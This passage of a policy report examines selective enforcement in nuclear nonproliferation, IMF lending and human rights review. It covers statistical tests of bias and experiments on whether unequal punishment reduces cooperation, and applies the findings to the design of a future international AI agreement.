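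Miller's argument does not justify how the United States treated Pakistan, which depended on American aid in the 1980s while secretly breaking its assurances to Washington. Reagan needed Pakistan too, so the threat to cut aid was not credible.

### Iraq, Libya and North Korea

American treatment of adversaries also varied a good deal. Iraq was an NPT member when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. For the rest of the decade Washington favoured Iraq in its war with Iran and licensed exports of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. They dismantled the programme during the 1990s. In 2003 the United States invaded, claiming that Iraq still had forbidden weapons programmes,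 but it found no active nuclear weapons programme.

Libya secretly bought centrifuges from Khan's network and gave up its programme in December 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. The IAEA's Board found Libya in noncompliance, but it informed the Security Council without asking for penalties and praised Libya's cooperation. The United States soon lifted its sanctions. The IAEA also found North Korea in noncompliance, in 1993, and the United States considered bombing the country's reactor. In 1994 it instead offered two power reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze of the nuclear programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then left the NPT, and it tested a bomb in 2006. It has faced severe sanctions since, but no attack, probably because it could devastate Seoul in response.

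In 2004 South Korea, a US ally, admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country noncompliant. The small quantity and South Korea's cooperation were reasonable grounds for leniency. However, safeguards agreements require states to declare such work whatever the amount, and it is hard to imagine the Board treating the same experiments in Iran as leniently.

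### Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. After inspectors found that it had hidden enrichment work for many years, the IAEA Board declared it in noncompliance in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

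On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in noncompliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites under safeguards. European governments brought back UN sanctions that September. The United States and Israel struck Iran again in 2026, and a fragile ceasefire was in place when the NPT's members met in New York in April.

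Critics see a plain double standard. Israel has nuclear weapons, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and keeps Dimona closed to inspectors, yet it bombed inspected facilities in Iran, a treaty member that had no bomb. The argument was persuasive well before the strikes. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) observed that many developing countries resisted holding Iran to account while Israel got "a pass". At the 2026 NPT review conference, Iran wanted the final document to condemn attacks on safeguarded sites as a violation of international law. The Indian analyst Sethi (2026) notes in *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026* that Western commentators were quick to blame Iran when the conference failed.

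Defenders of the pressure on Iran reply that Israel and Iran are not comparable violators. Iran had promised not to seek the bomb, accepted inspections and then failed to account for nuclear material, as the Board found in a formal vote. Many governments besides those of the United States and Israel shared the concern. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), members of the Western group and others wanted the conference to mention the Board's finding. The American delegation insisted on keeping a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference president then decided not to put the text forward, so the third review conference in a row ended without an agreed document.

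The defenders are right about the finding, but it did not authorise the bombing. When Israel attacked, the Board had not yet referred the new case to the Security Council, and the Council had not approved an attack. The agency's director general said that week that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The reaction to the bombing is also better evidence of a double standard than the finding is. The United States voted with the rest of the Council to condemn the attack on Osirak, but the Council could not condemn the attacks on Iran over an American veto. A government could therefore believe both that Iran had broken its obligations and that the states enforcing them had broken other rules without penalty.

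### Alliance, dependence and timing

| State | NPT member | Main American response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | From 1975 | Pressure through the alliance | No weapons |
| South Korea | From 1975 | Threats to loans and security ties | Stopped |
| Taiwan | From 1970 | Pressure, then forced closure of a reactor | Stopped |
| Israel | No | Pressure until 1969, then tolerance | Undeclared arsenal |
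| Pakistan | No | Aid cut, waivers, second aid cut | Tested in 1998 |
| India | No | Lost supplies, later an exemption | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Iraq | From 1969 | Tolerance, then war and sanctions | Programme dismantled |
| Libya | From 1975 | Sanctions, then their removal | Programme given up |
| North Korea | 1985–2003 | Reactor deal, then sanctions | Tested from 2006 |
| Iran | From 1970 | Sanctions, a deal, then strikes | No known weapon |

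The United States' response to a friendly country's nuclear programme depended on which side needed the other more. Friendship gave Washington a reason to be lenient, but also support it could withhold. The allies that gave up their programmes depended heavily on American protection and had less to offer in return, while Pakistan in the 1980s could offer access to the Afghan war.

Changes in how Washington treated one country are stronger evidence than differences in how it treated several, because a single country's enemies and geography stay much the same. Washington gave Israel a near-ultimatum in 1963 but tolerated its weapons programme after 1969. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990. Both countries' programmes were more advanced when Washington was lenient than when it first applied pressure. If penalties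 followed the seriousness of the conduct, one would expect them to have increased as the programmes advanced.

Treaty membership complicates the charge of favouritism, because Israel, Pakistan and India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so could not violate it. Pakistan is still a case of selective enforcement, because American law set a penalty and the president suspended it for a useful partner. The 2004 case of South Korea comes closer to unequal treatment under the treaty, but South Korea's offence was much smaller than Iran's.

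Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations. Israel and Taiwan differed not only in their dependence on Washington but also in their treaty obligations, their support in Congress and the dates of their disputes. American policy became stricter everywhere after India's test in 1974, so in 1969 Washington might have been more lenient toward a Taiwanese programme as advanced as Israel's. The archives are also incomplete. Censors have removed much of the intelligence on Dimona, and American files contain little about governments that considered a bomb and dropped the idea before anyone in Washington noticed. Historians have also concentrated on programmes that caused crises, so these ten are a poor sample for estimating how often the United States was lenient toward its friends.

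## Statistical measures of bias in who gets punished

To measure bias, researchers need the enforcement rate, which is the share of comparable violations that draw a penalty. Penalty counts alone, however large, do not show how often enforcers spare their allies. If adversaries received ten penalties and allies two, the adversaries might have broken the rules five times as often. Researchers therefore have to count unpunished violations too, and know how serious each violation was and how likely inspectors were to find it.

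### A worked example

Suppose the main enforcer's allies commit 20 violations of an agreement and its adversaries also commit 20. The enforcer penalises four of the allies' violations (20 percent) and 14 of the adversaries' (70 percent). But the adversaries committed more of the grave violations.

| Group | Grave violations | Penalties for these | Minor violations | Penalties for these | Overall rate |
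|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 4 | 2 (50%) | 16 | 2 (12.5%) | 20% |
| Adversaries | 12 | 11 (92%) | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 70% |

To separate bias from gravity, one can apply each group's rates to the same mix of cases. Of the 40 violations, 40 percent were grave and 60 percent minor. With that mix, the rates become

allies: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 27.5 percent

adversaries: 0.4 × 91.7 + 0.6 × 37.5 = 59.2 percent

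Adjusting for gravity reduces the gap from 50 percentage points to about 32, so gravity explains a little over a third of it. The adjusted gap would be 28 points using the allies' mix of cases and 35 using the adversaries'. The remaining gap may be bias, but it may also reflect something the two categories miss, such as whether the violator confessed and cooperated, as South Korea did in 2004. Forty cases is a small sample. If alliance made no difference, and the enforcer still imposed the same total number of penalties in each category, the allies would receive four or fewer penalties by chance about 4 percent of the time.

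A harder problem is that the enforcer often decides what counts as a violation and how grave it is. If its governing board relabelled the allies' two unpunished grave violations as minor, no penalty would change, but the allies would appear to have been punished for every grave violation. The adjusted rates would become 42 and 56 percent, hiding more than half of the measured bias. A board can also keep violations off the record, much as the State Department did in 1975 when it declined to tell Congress that Israel had nuclear weapons. If the board never recorded eight of the allies' unpunished minor violations, their overall punishment rate would rise from 20 to 33 percent.

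Uneven detection can distort enforcement rates in either direction. If inspectors found all the adversaries' violations but only half of the allies', the allies actually committed 40 violations, and their true enforcement rate is 10 percent. But an agency that watches adversaries more closely will find more of their trivial violations. If it leaves most of those unpunished, the adversaries' enforcement rate will fall, and the agency will look more lenient towards them than it is.

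To tell whether the enforcer is too soft on allies or too hard on adversaries, researchers also need to look at states that are neither. Even a perfect comparison of allies with adversaries would show only the gap between them. If the adjusted rate for these other states were 57 percent, nearly all of the gap would come from protecting allies, and if it were 30 percent, nearly all would come from singling out adversaries.

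### Friendship and military reach in nuclear policy

*Force or Friendship?*, by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, tested two explanations of great powers' nonproliferation policies from 1945 to 2000. It found some support for the common suspicion that great powers oppose nuclear weapons in enemy hands and tolerate them among friends, but whether a great power could use military force against the state seeking the bomb explained its policy significantly better. On this second explanation, a great power resists when it can use force against the state, because a bomb there would limit its freedom of action. Otherwise it loses little and may even help the state get the bomb, which will mostly constrain other, stronger powers.

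This fits the pressure that the United States put on Taiwan and South Korea. American forces could operate in most of the world, so the United States had something to lose even when a friendly country acquired nuclear weapons. Anderson and Bell (2023) also describe American coercion of both allies and adversaries. They argue that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective as the balance of power worsens, domestic politics polarises and the United States loses legitimacy, so patterns from before 2000 may be a poor guide to the next few decades.

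Kroenig's result is consistent with selective enforcement by the great powers. A government that punishes whatever threatens its own freedom of action is applying a different standard from the treaty's, even if it punishes some of its friends. The study is also only an indirect test of NPT enforcement, because its period begins 23 years before the treaty opened for signature and opposing a weapons programme is different from penalising a breach. Still, it shows that a researcher who sorted states only into friends and enemies could miss the most important difference between them.

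### Loan suspensions at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offers a cleaner test, because it pays out its loans in instalments and attaches measurable targets to them. In most cases it suspends payment automatically when a borrower misses a target. Lending resumes only when the Executive Board, which represents the member governments, approves it, and the Board can soften the conditions first. IMF researchers found that 70 percent of programmes in the 1990s stopped at some point because the borrower had not complied.

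Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, used the length of these suspensions to measure how strictly the IMF enforced its conditions in 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. Stone estimated the chance that a country in good standing would lose access to IMF money in a given month, and the chance that a suspended country would regain it. Stone then examined how these chances varied with a country's ties to the United States, France and Britain, after allowing for its economic policies, domestic politics and size. The ties included American aid, similar voting in the UN General Assembly, and membership of the Commonwealth or of the CFA Franc Zone, a currency area that France backs.

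Countries with these ties got their money back much sooner:

| Tie to a donor country | Best estimate of how much it shortened a suspension | Smallest effect consistent with the data (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rather than lowest American aid | About 18 months | 4.7 months |
| CFA Franc Zone membership | Almost 17 months | 6 months |
| Commonwealth membership | 12 months | 2 weeks |

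In any given month, a suspended CFA member was about four times as likely to regain access as a similar country without such ties. Suspensions were also more than seven months shorter for countries with the highest scores for voting like France at the UN than for those with the lowest. Voting like the United States had no significant effect, and neither did French or British aid. Stone suggests that France cared more than the United States or Britain about African countries' foreign policies because it had military and economic commitments across Africa.

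The estimate for American aid needs some caution because the comparison between the top and bottom of the scale is largely a comparison with Egypt, which received about $2 billion in the early 1990s, when the sample average was $32 million. A more typical difference in aid (one standard deviation) changed the length of a suspension by between less than one month and three and a half months.

Countries with more American aid also lost access more often. Stone attributes this to their expectation of short suspensions, which gave them less reason to meet their targets. A country without American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was highest. A simple count of penalties would therefore make the IMF look harsher toward the countries with American protection. Suppose a country with a patron has four suspensions of six months each, while a country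 without one has a single suspension of 24 months. Both lose access for two years, but the IMF was four times as hard on the protected country by number of penalties and four times as hard on the other by months of suspension per violation.

Stone considered several innocent explanations for the leniency. A country's quota, which reflects its size, had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that the IMF favoured large economies. CFA members did not stay in good standing longer, as they should have if they had better economic policies. Losing access did not make coup attempts any more likely, which weakens the argument that donors were lenient because they feared a long suspension would bring down a fragile government. But elected cabinets probably lasted at least four months longer while their country was in good standing, so donors did have a way to help governments they liked.

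If short suspensions encourage violations, CFA and Commonwealth members should have lost access more often, but the data do not clearly show that they did. Falling currency reserves, a common IMF target, predicted suspensions only weakly, and inflation and domestic credit did not predict them at all. The evidence that technical rules decide when a suspension begins is therefore weaker than the evidence that politics affects when it ends. Some unequal treatment also had little to do with patrons. Other things being equal, far-right governments faced suspensions at least four months longer than far-left ones. Stone thinks the IMF pushed far-right governments harder because they were more willing to reform.

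The study also suggests that donor governments, rather than the IMF's own staff, cause the leniency. An earlier theory blamed the staff, who have an interest in lending because it justifies their budget. If that were right, enforcement should have been strictest in the countries that mattered most to donor governments, which would have watched the staff most closely there. Stone found that enforcement was most lenient in those countries. Donors benefit in the long run from consistent enforcement, but in a particular case they often want something else more. Pakistan lost access to IMF money after its nuclear test and regained it in 2001 when it agreed to help the United States against the Taliban, although its economic management had stayed poor. Nuclear enforcement has a similar split between inspectors and governments.

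### Criticism of human rights records

Human rights bodies have few penalties beyond public criticism, but they record a great deal of it. Every few years, each UN member undergoes the Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments recommend improvements and the state under review publicly states which it accepts. The first two rounds produced more than 40,000 recommendations. Because every state is reviewed, governments cannot keep an ally off the agenda, which removes one source of bias.

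Governments can still choose what to criticise. Using data from the review, Terman and Byun (2021) found in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* that how states treated friends and adversaries depended on the issue. States tended to criticise adversaries on sensitive subjects that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer subjects with friends. On some violations, they were more likely to criticise a partner, contrary to the common belief that states condemn adversaries and coddle friends whatever the violation.

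An average over all issues can hide this. Suppose a government criticises 60 percent of its adversaries and 20 percent of its allies over political prisoners, and does the reverse over girls' schooling. If the two issues count equally, it criticises both groups at a rate of 40 percent and looks even-handed. Yet it criticises adversaries at three times the rate of allies over political prisoners, the issue on which criticism could weaken a government's hold on power. The same could happen under an AI agreement if a board issued as many findings against allies as against adversaries, but cited the allies for late paperwork and the adversaries for forbidden training runs.

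Bias can also change over time. Lebovic and Voeten (2006), in *The Politics of Shame*, studied the UN Commission on Human Rights, the predecessor of the current Human Rights Council, from 1977 to 2001. During the Cold War, its choice of targets depended heavily on partisan ties and power politics. Afterward, states' actual violations and treaty commitments mattered more. Enforcement of an AI agreement might start with little bias and become more biased as rivalry grew.

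The results on criticism are hard to apply to sanctions because what a government risks by criticizing depends on its relationship with the target. Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, describes adversaries as quick to condemn abuses and allies as reluctant to impose meaningful sanctions. A government may lose almost nothing by rebuking an adversary, but rebuking an ally puts a useful relationship at risk. Sanctions also hurt the sender's own trade, so governments might be less eager to use them even against adversaries.

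A state can also drop out of the data. The United States announced in August 2025 that it would boycott its Universal Periodic Review and did not appear on 7 November, according to CGLJ's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). The Human Rights Council urged it to resume cooperation and aimed to reschedule the review for November 2026. A boycott leaves researchers with no recommendations to compare for that state. If they left it out, they would measure bias only among governments that agreed to be reviewed.

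### Which crises the Security Council takes up

The Security Council chooses which crises to address, so a study of its bias has to include those it ignored. *Paths to Intervention* (Binder 2015) does this for about 30 humanitarian crises after the Cold War. It uses fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how far each case has certain features and then looks for combinations that go with strong action. Four features mattered in combination: the extent of human suffering, the effects on neighbouring countries, the target state's ability to resist, and the resources the UN had already committed. The severity of a crisis therefore influenced the Council, but a strong state could expect gentler treatment than a weak one for similar conduct.

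Great powers' military interventions suggest that protecting friends contributes more to bias than punishing adversaries does. Cambridge University Press' *Great power interventions still predictable in an unpredictable world* (2025) summarises a study of civil wars, arms transfers and Security Council debates over four decades. It concludes that great powers overwhelmingly intervene to rescue allies and protect clients, and very rarely to punish "rogue states". This evidence is only suggestive, because military intervention is not a penalty for breaking a treaty. But if treaty enforcement works the same way, a watchdog that looked only for unfair punishment of adversaries would miss most of the bias.

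### Where the studies agree

Power or political ties affected enforcement in all of these settings, but the factors that mattered varied. Military reach mattered more than friendship in nuclear policy, while aid and former colonial links mattered at the IMF. The seriousness of the conduct also had some influence, at least on the Security Council and on human rights criticism after the Cold War. The evidence does not support treating enforcement as purely political or applying a single estimate of bias to a new agreement.

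The studies also suggest that formally equal treatment at one stage can be followed by favouritism at the next. Borrowers with patrons were still suspended, but they benefited when other governments decided how long the suspension would last. Reviews showed a similar pattern, with governments benefiting from their friends' choice of which subjects to raise. Someone checking an AI agreement only for findings of noncompliance could therefore miss favouritism in what happens afterwards. The dispute over the International Criminal Court's choice of cases concerns an earlier stage, the selection of situations to investigate.

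All of these results are observational. Governments choose their allies, and a state may become an ally partly because it behaves well in ways researchers have not measured. Stone's comparison of different outcomes for the same countries reduces but does not remove this problem.

### What an AI regime would have to publish

An AI agreement could make such tests much easier if its members agreed on the records before the first dispute. The minimum would be something like this:

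| Record | Use in measuring bias |
|---|---|
| Inspections and monitored computing power, by country | Estimating the chance of detection |
| Every suspected violation, including those the board dropped | Counting violations that drew no penalty |
| Size of the breach, and a gravity rating made before any talk of penalties | Comparing similar cases |
| Votes, reasons and waivers | Finding the stage at which treatment diverged |
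| Dates on which each penalty began and ended | Measuring severity as well as frequency |

A compute threshold would make the gravity of a violation easier to measure, because an inspector could report whether a training run exceeded the limit by 10 percent or by a factor of ten. But a small breach by a developer with poor security might be more dangerous than a larger one by a more secure developer. Reviewers could rate such differences from a written summary that doesn't name the state, although the details of a very large training run would probably reveal which state it was.

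States would object that these records expose military or commercial secrets. The agency could publish coded entries after a delay and let outside researchers examine the full files under supervision. Some secrecy would probably remain, as at the IAEA, which restricts its country-by-country inspection figures. But if the agency published only the penalties, critics and defenders of the agreement would lack the data to settle whether punishment was biased.

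The greater difficulty may be a shortage of violations. A researcher would need about 35 violations in each group, or 70 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one in the worked example (59 against 28 percent) at the 5 percent significance level. If an AI agreement produced five violations a year, that would take 14 years, and the leading states, the technology and the rules might all have changed by then.

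Routine decisions could reveal favouritism towards some states before an agency had to decide whether to punish any of them. The agency could publish how long each state took to answer a question, how often it asked for a delay, how often inspectors agreed to one, and how long each unresolved anomaly stayed open. Stone's data were useful partly because they recorded each country's standing every month, which gave almost 7,000 observations from 53 countries. Observations of the same country in successive months are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 7,000 separate cases would.

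## Tests of whether unequal treatment reduces cooperation

Governments might resent a double standard and still comply, as they do with many rules they dislike, so evidence that enforcers favour some states does not show that other states cooperate less because of it. Researchers have looked for an effect by comparing many countries over decades and by running experiments in which they change the fairness of a rule and see how people respond. The main country comparison found no effect, while the experiments usually find one.

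### The linkage debate

The country comparison concerns the nuclear-weapon states' promise to negotiate disarmament. Many diplomats and commentators believe that failing to keep this promise weakens support for nonproliferation, a claim known as linkage. The case concerns the enforcers' own conduct more than their treatment of comparable violators, but it is the best-studied example of alleged hypocrisy in arms control.

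The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf distinguishes two forms of the claim. In direct linkage, a nuclear state's weapons or policies prompt another state to seek its own weapons. In indirect linkage, states without nuclear weapons become less willing to help enforce the treaty, so a country that wants a bomb faces fewer obstacles. Most critics deny that either link exists. Some predict a reverse linkage, in which cuts to the American arsenal make allies doubt US protection and consider building their own weapons.

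Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested whether the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to three kinds of outcome: whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to others, and how states voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence of a relationship with any of them, even when he measured American nuclear weapons in other ways. In his view, other security, economic and political considerations drive these decisions, and American nuclear posture explains little. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) had also found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures affect the spread of weapons.

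This is good evidence against the strong claim that proliferation rises and falls with the American arsenal, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Every country faced the same arsenal in a given year, so 67 years of data contain only 67 values for its size. Those values follow a simple path, rising to about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and falling to about 5,000 by the end. Much else changed over the same decades, and the Cold War ended. Only nine countries besides the United States acquired nuclear weapons in that time, so any estimate rests on very few cases.

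Opposite effects could also cancel out. Suppose deep cuts to the American nuclear arsenal reduced the number of non-aligned states exploring nuclear weapons from four to three, but raised the number of worried allies doing so from one to two. The total would stay at five, so a study that looked only at it would find no linkage, even though both groups had responded.

### Arsenals and expectations

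*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012) collects the arguments for and against the claim that disarmament increases support for nonproliferation. It sorts them by the factor they rely on: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will tend to increase this support, but will not solve all of the nonproliferation regime's problems.

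*Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, an International Security policy brief on this work, explains Knopf's reasoning. He infers that some link between disarmament and nonproliferation probably exists, and that its strength varies, because neither side's arguments apply everywhere. Sceptics, for example, say that states seek the bomb because of regional rivals, so the nuclear powers' disarmament record is irrelevant to them, but sometimes the rival is a nuclear power, as China is for India. This reasoning shows that a link is possible in some cases, but not how often it occurs or how much it matters. Knopf expects the effect to be modest.

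He considers fairness the strongest reason to expect linkage. Nuclear states have asked other governments to accept new duties, such as the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol and limits on making nuclear fuel, before keeping their own side of the original bargain. Psychologists have found that people react strongly to a broken bargain. Some governments might therefore refuse to help strengthen the treaty even though they would not want anyone else to get nuclear weapons.

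Knopf also thinks that the number of warheads is a poor measure of good faith, because non-nuclear states pay more attention to policies that suggest an intention to keep nuclear weapons forever. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including a ban on nuclear tests. The US Senate had rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, so a diplomat who cared most about it would have seen a broken promise, even though the American arsenal was by then far smaller than in the 1960s.

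Kroenig and Knopf can therefore both be right, because they relate different conduct to different responses:

| | Kroenig | Knopf |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of the nuclear states | Size of the American arsenal | Signs of commitment to disarmament |
| Response of other states | Seeking weapons, helping others to get them, Security Council votes | Support for stricter rules and for enforcing them |
| Method | Statistics for 1945–2011 | Comparison of arguments |

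A government that never wanted a bomb but refuses wider inspections in protest would count as a success in most of Kroenig's data. The Security Council votes come closest to measuring cooperation, but at most 15 states have seats at any time, and five of those are the nuclear-weapon states. A better test would measure whether events such as the Senate's vote changed how quickly other states accepted new inspections. Quiet refusals would still be hard to interpret, because governments that delay seldom say why publicly.

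### An unequal treaty can still restrain its members

Even if unfairness reduces cooperation, an unfair treaty may be much better than none. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that membership of the NPT makes a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises their reasons. The treaty gives members information about one another's capabilities and intentions, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics also helps keep governments compliant. Neither mechanism requires members to think the treaty is fair.

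Verdier's ratification data suggest that states with no interest in a bomb are the most likely to join, so comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look extremely effective even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all of them join. Of the 20 interested states, four join and 16 stay out, and half of each group pursue a bomb. Then about 2 percent of members (two of 84) pursue one, compared with half of non-members.

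Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join. But CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that quantitative studies have reached varying results, and asks whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding makes it harder to argue that an unequal agreement is bound to fail. It cannot show whether a more equal treaty would have worked better, because there has been only one NPT.

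### Games with unequal punishment

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to join, because researchers assign people to different rules at random. Most use a game in which each player can keep some money or contribute it to a common fund that benefits everyone.

*Procedural justice in punishment systems* (Van Prooijen, Gallucci and Toeset, 2008) is the closest laboratory test of selective enforcement. In two experiments, groups played a game based on trust. In one version, any member who defected would be punished. In another, some members would escape punishment for defecting, and a third version had no punishment. Participants cooperated less when punishment was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent.

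Fear of penalties cannot explain why cooperation fell below its level without punishment, because a player who cared only about penalties should cooperate at least as much when some defectors are punished as when none are. The psychologists traced the drop to unfair punishment, which made people feel like marginal members of the group. In the model of compliance used earlier, this is a fall in *L*, the weight of felt obligation, and it outweighed any deterrence from the inconsistent penalties.

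*Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* (Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) studied bias that arises without any rule requiring it. The researchers put 144 students into 36 groups of four. In half the groups everyone studied the same subject, either psychology or pedagogy, and the other half had two students from each. In every round a player could keep 20 units or contribute them all. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group. If everyone contributed, each player got 32 units, but a player who kept the units while the other three contributed got 44.

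Each group played 20 rounds with punishment and 20 without. Players could spend one unit to take three from another player, and nobody learned who had punished whom. Contributions averaged:

| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 63.5% | 80.1% | 16.6 points |
| Mixed | 62.7% | 67.2% | 4.5 points |

Players in the mixed groups punished someone from the other subject 20.2 percent of the time and someone from their own 17.7 percent. This bias was small, and players received about as much punishment overall as in the other groups, but punishment lost nearly three-quarters of its benefit in the mixed groups.

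Unexpectedly, players gave students from the other subject extra punishment whether or not those students had contributed, rather than just being more lenient towards free-riders from their own subject. The gap was similar, at 2.4 points, in a second experiment in which 276 participants judged members of a different group. The equivalent under an AI agreement would be a board that penalised rival states even when they complied.

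It is less clear that the bias caused the loss of cooperation. The researchers varied the make-up of the groups, not the bias itself, and mixed groups may differ in other ways. Punishment in mixed groups also depended less on whether a player had contributed, so it may have failed because it gave players less incentive to contribute, even if no one felt wronged.

### Elected monitors in Uganda

Legitimacy could also affect compliance without any resentment of bias, if people obey an authority more readily when they have had a say in choosing it. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, tested this with 1,541 members of farmer associations in 50 Ugandan communities. In groups of about ten, each farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and split it equally among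 the group.

Some groups played without punishment. In others, one member became a monitor after two rounds and could spend a coin to take three from a farmer whose contribution seemed too low. Some of these groups chose the monitor by lottery and the rest by secret ballot. Compared with farmers in groups without a monitor, farmers contributed 15 percent more under a monitor chosen by lottery and 25 percent more under an elected one.

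There is little evidence that farmers contributed more under elected monitors because those monitors were stricter. Elected monitors and those chosen by lottery punished about the same number of people per round. In the first round with a monitor, before farmers had seen anyone punished, they were already contributing about 9 percent more under elected monitors. After being punished, farmers raised their next contribution by almost one coin under an elected monitor and by 0.57 coins under one chosen by lottery. There was weak evidence that elected monitors expected higher contributions, so strictness may explain a little of the difference.

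Monitors saw only the amounts contributed, not who had given them, so neither kind of monitor could favour friends. The experiment shows that the choice of enforcer can matter even without bias, but it did not test what happens when a legitimate enforcer plays favourites. The result fits Tyler's survey of Chicago residents, which had no randomized comparison.

Unequal power to punish can even help a group if its members agree to it. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their punishment power to others. Groups in which everyone kept their own power failed to overcome free-riding. When transfers were possible, cooperative players who did not want to punish gave their power to those who did, and cooperation lasted. States might similarly accept a strong enforcement board more readily than permanent seats for powerful states, especially if they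 could later withdraw their support.

Like Tyler's survey, these games are a weak guide to how governments behave, because the players were individuals making decisions about small sums. The experiments are good evidence that unfair enforcement can reduce cooperation, but their percentages can't be assumed to hold for states.

### Public support for sharing the costs of climate agreements

Voters can make it easier or harder for a democratic government to join an international agreement. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements varied randomly on six features, including the cost to households, the number of participating countries and the rule for dividing costs between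 countries.

Household cost mattered most to respondents. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 percent of national income lowered support by about 10 percentage points. But they also cared about who else paid. An agreement that divided costs by current emissions got 5 to 7 points more support than one that charged only rich countries. One that charged rich countries more than poor ones got about as much support as the emissions-based agreement. Respondents seemed willing to accept lighter duties for poorer countries, but less willing to exempt them completely.

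Household cost was a separate feature of each agreement, so these preferences do not simply reflect a wish to pay less. But all four countries were wealthy. Bechtel and Scheve warn that people in developing countries might answer differently, and many would probably be more sympathetic to a rule that only rich countries should pay.

Support also rose with wider participation, by 9 points when the number of members increased from 20 to 80 and by 15 when it increased to 160. Jordan's (2013) summary of the published version, *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, gives about 15 points for the first increase alone. The effect of wider participation was almost twice as large among people who had matched others' generosity in a separate game, which suggests that reciprocity was part of the reason. It was also larger among people who cared more about cutting emissions, so respondents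 probably also thought that wider agreements would work better.

For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout surveyed about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom in 2019. They asked about a carbon tax, which a country can adopt alone or alongside others. People were more willing to bear the costs if other countries contributed too, according to ECONtribute, a German research cluster to which Bechtel belongs.

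If attitudes to AI are similar, voters would be less supportive of limits on their own country's AI companies if a major rival were exempt. However, these surveys measure support for joining an agreement, not whether a government that has already joined would break the rules because another member escaped punishment.

Respondents also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to monitoring by national governments. A low penalty for missing targets made an agreement more popular in France and Germany, but not clearly in the other two countries. High penalties reduced support by about 5 points overall. Voters may therefore accept even-handed enforcement more readily if the penalties are modest.

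### Charges of hypocrisy against the enforcer

A government accused of breaking a rule often replies that its accuser has done the same. In 2021, researchers tested the effect of this tactic, called whataboutism, on 2,452 American adults. Respondents read two invented news stories, one about a country secretly funding a candidate in a French election and one about a country abusing refugees. The offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany. In each story, the United States condemned the conduct and threatened punishment, and the accused government declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards.

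Compared with a refusal to comment, the accusations had these effects, in percentage points:

| American misconduct that the accused government raised | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No clear change |

The tactic worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, so it did not depend on respondents liking the accuser. Their answers suggest that it worked mainly by making them less likely to think that American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. This loss of credibility explained roughly a third of the fall in approval.

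These results suggest that hypocrisy can weaken enforcement, which is a different effect from the one in the games. The respondents lived in the enforcing country, and the charge of hypocrisy made them less willing to punish another country. In the model of compliance, that would lower *q*, the chance that a detected violation brings punishment, without changing anyone's sense of obligation. If the United States accused another country of exceeding a limit on AI training, recent evidence that an American company had also exceeded it could weaken Americans' support for a penalty.

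The experiment probably shows the tactic at its strongest. In the stories, independent fact-checkers had confirmed the charges against the United States, whereas real accusations are often disputed or misleading, and people answered immediately after reading them. A president may also impose sanctions without much public support. The study doesn't show how people in other countries would react, although an enforcer often needs their governments' cooperation.

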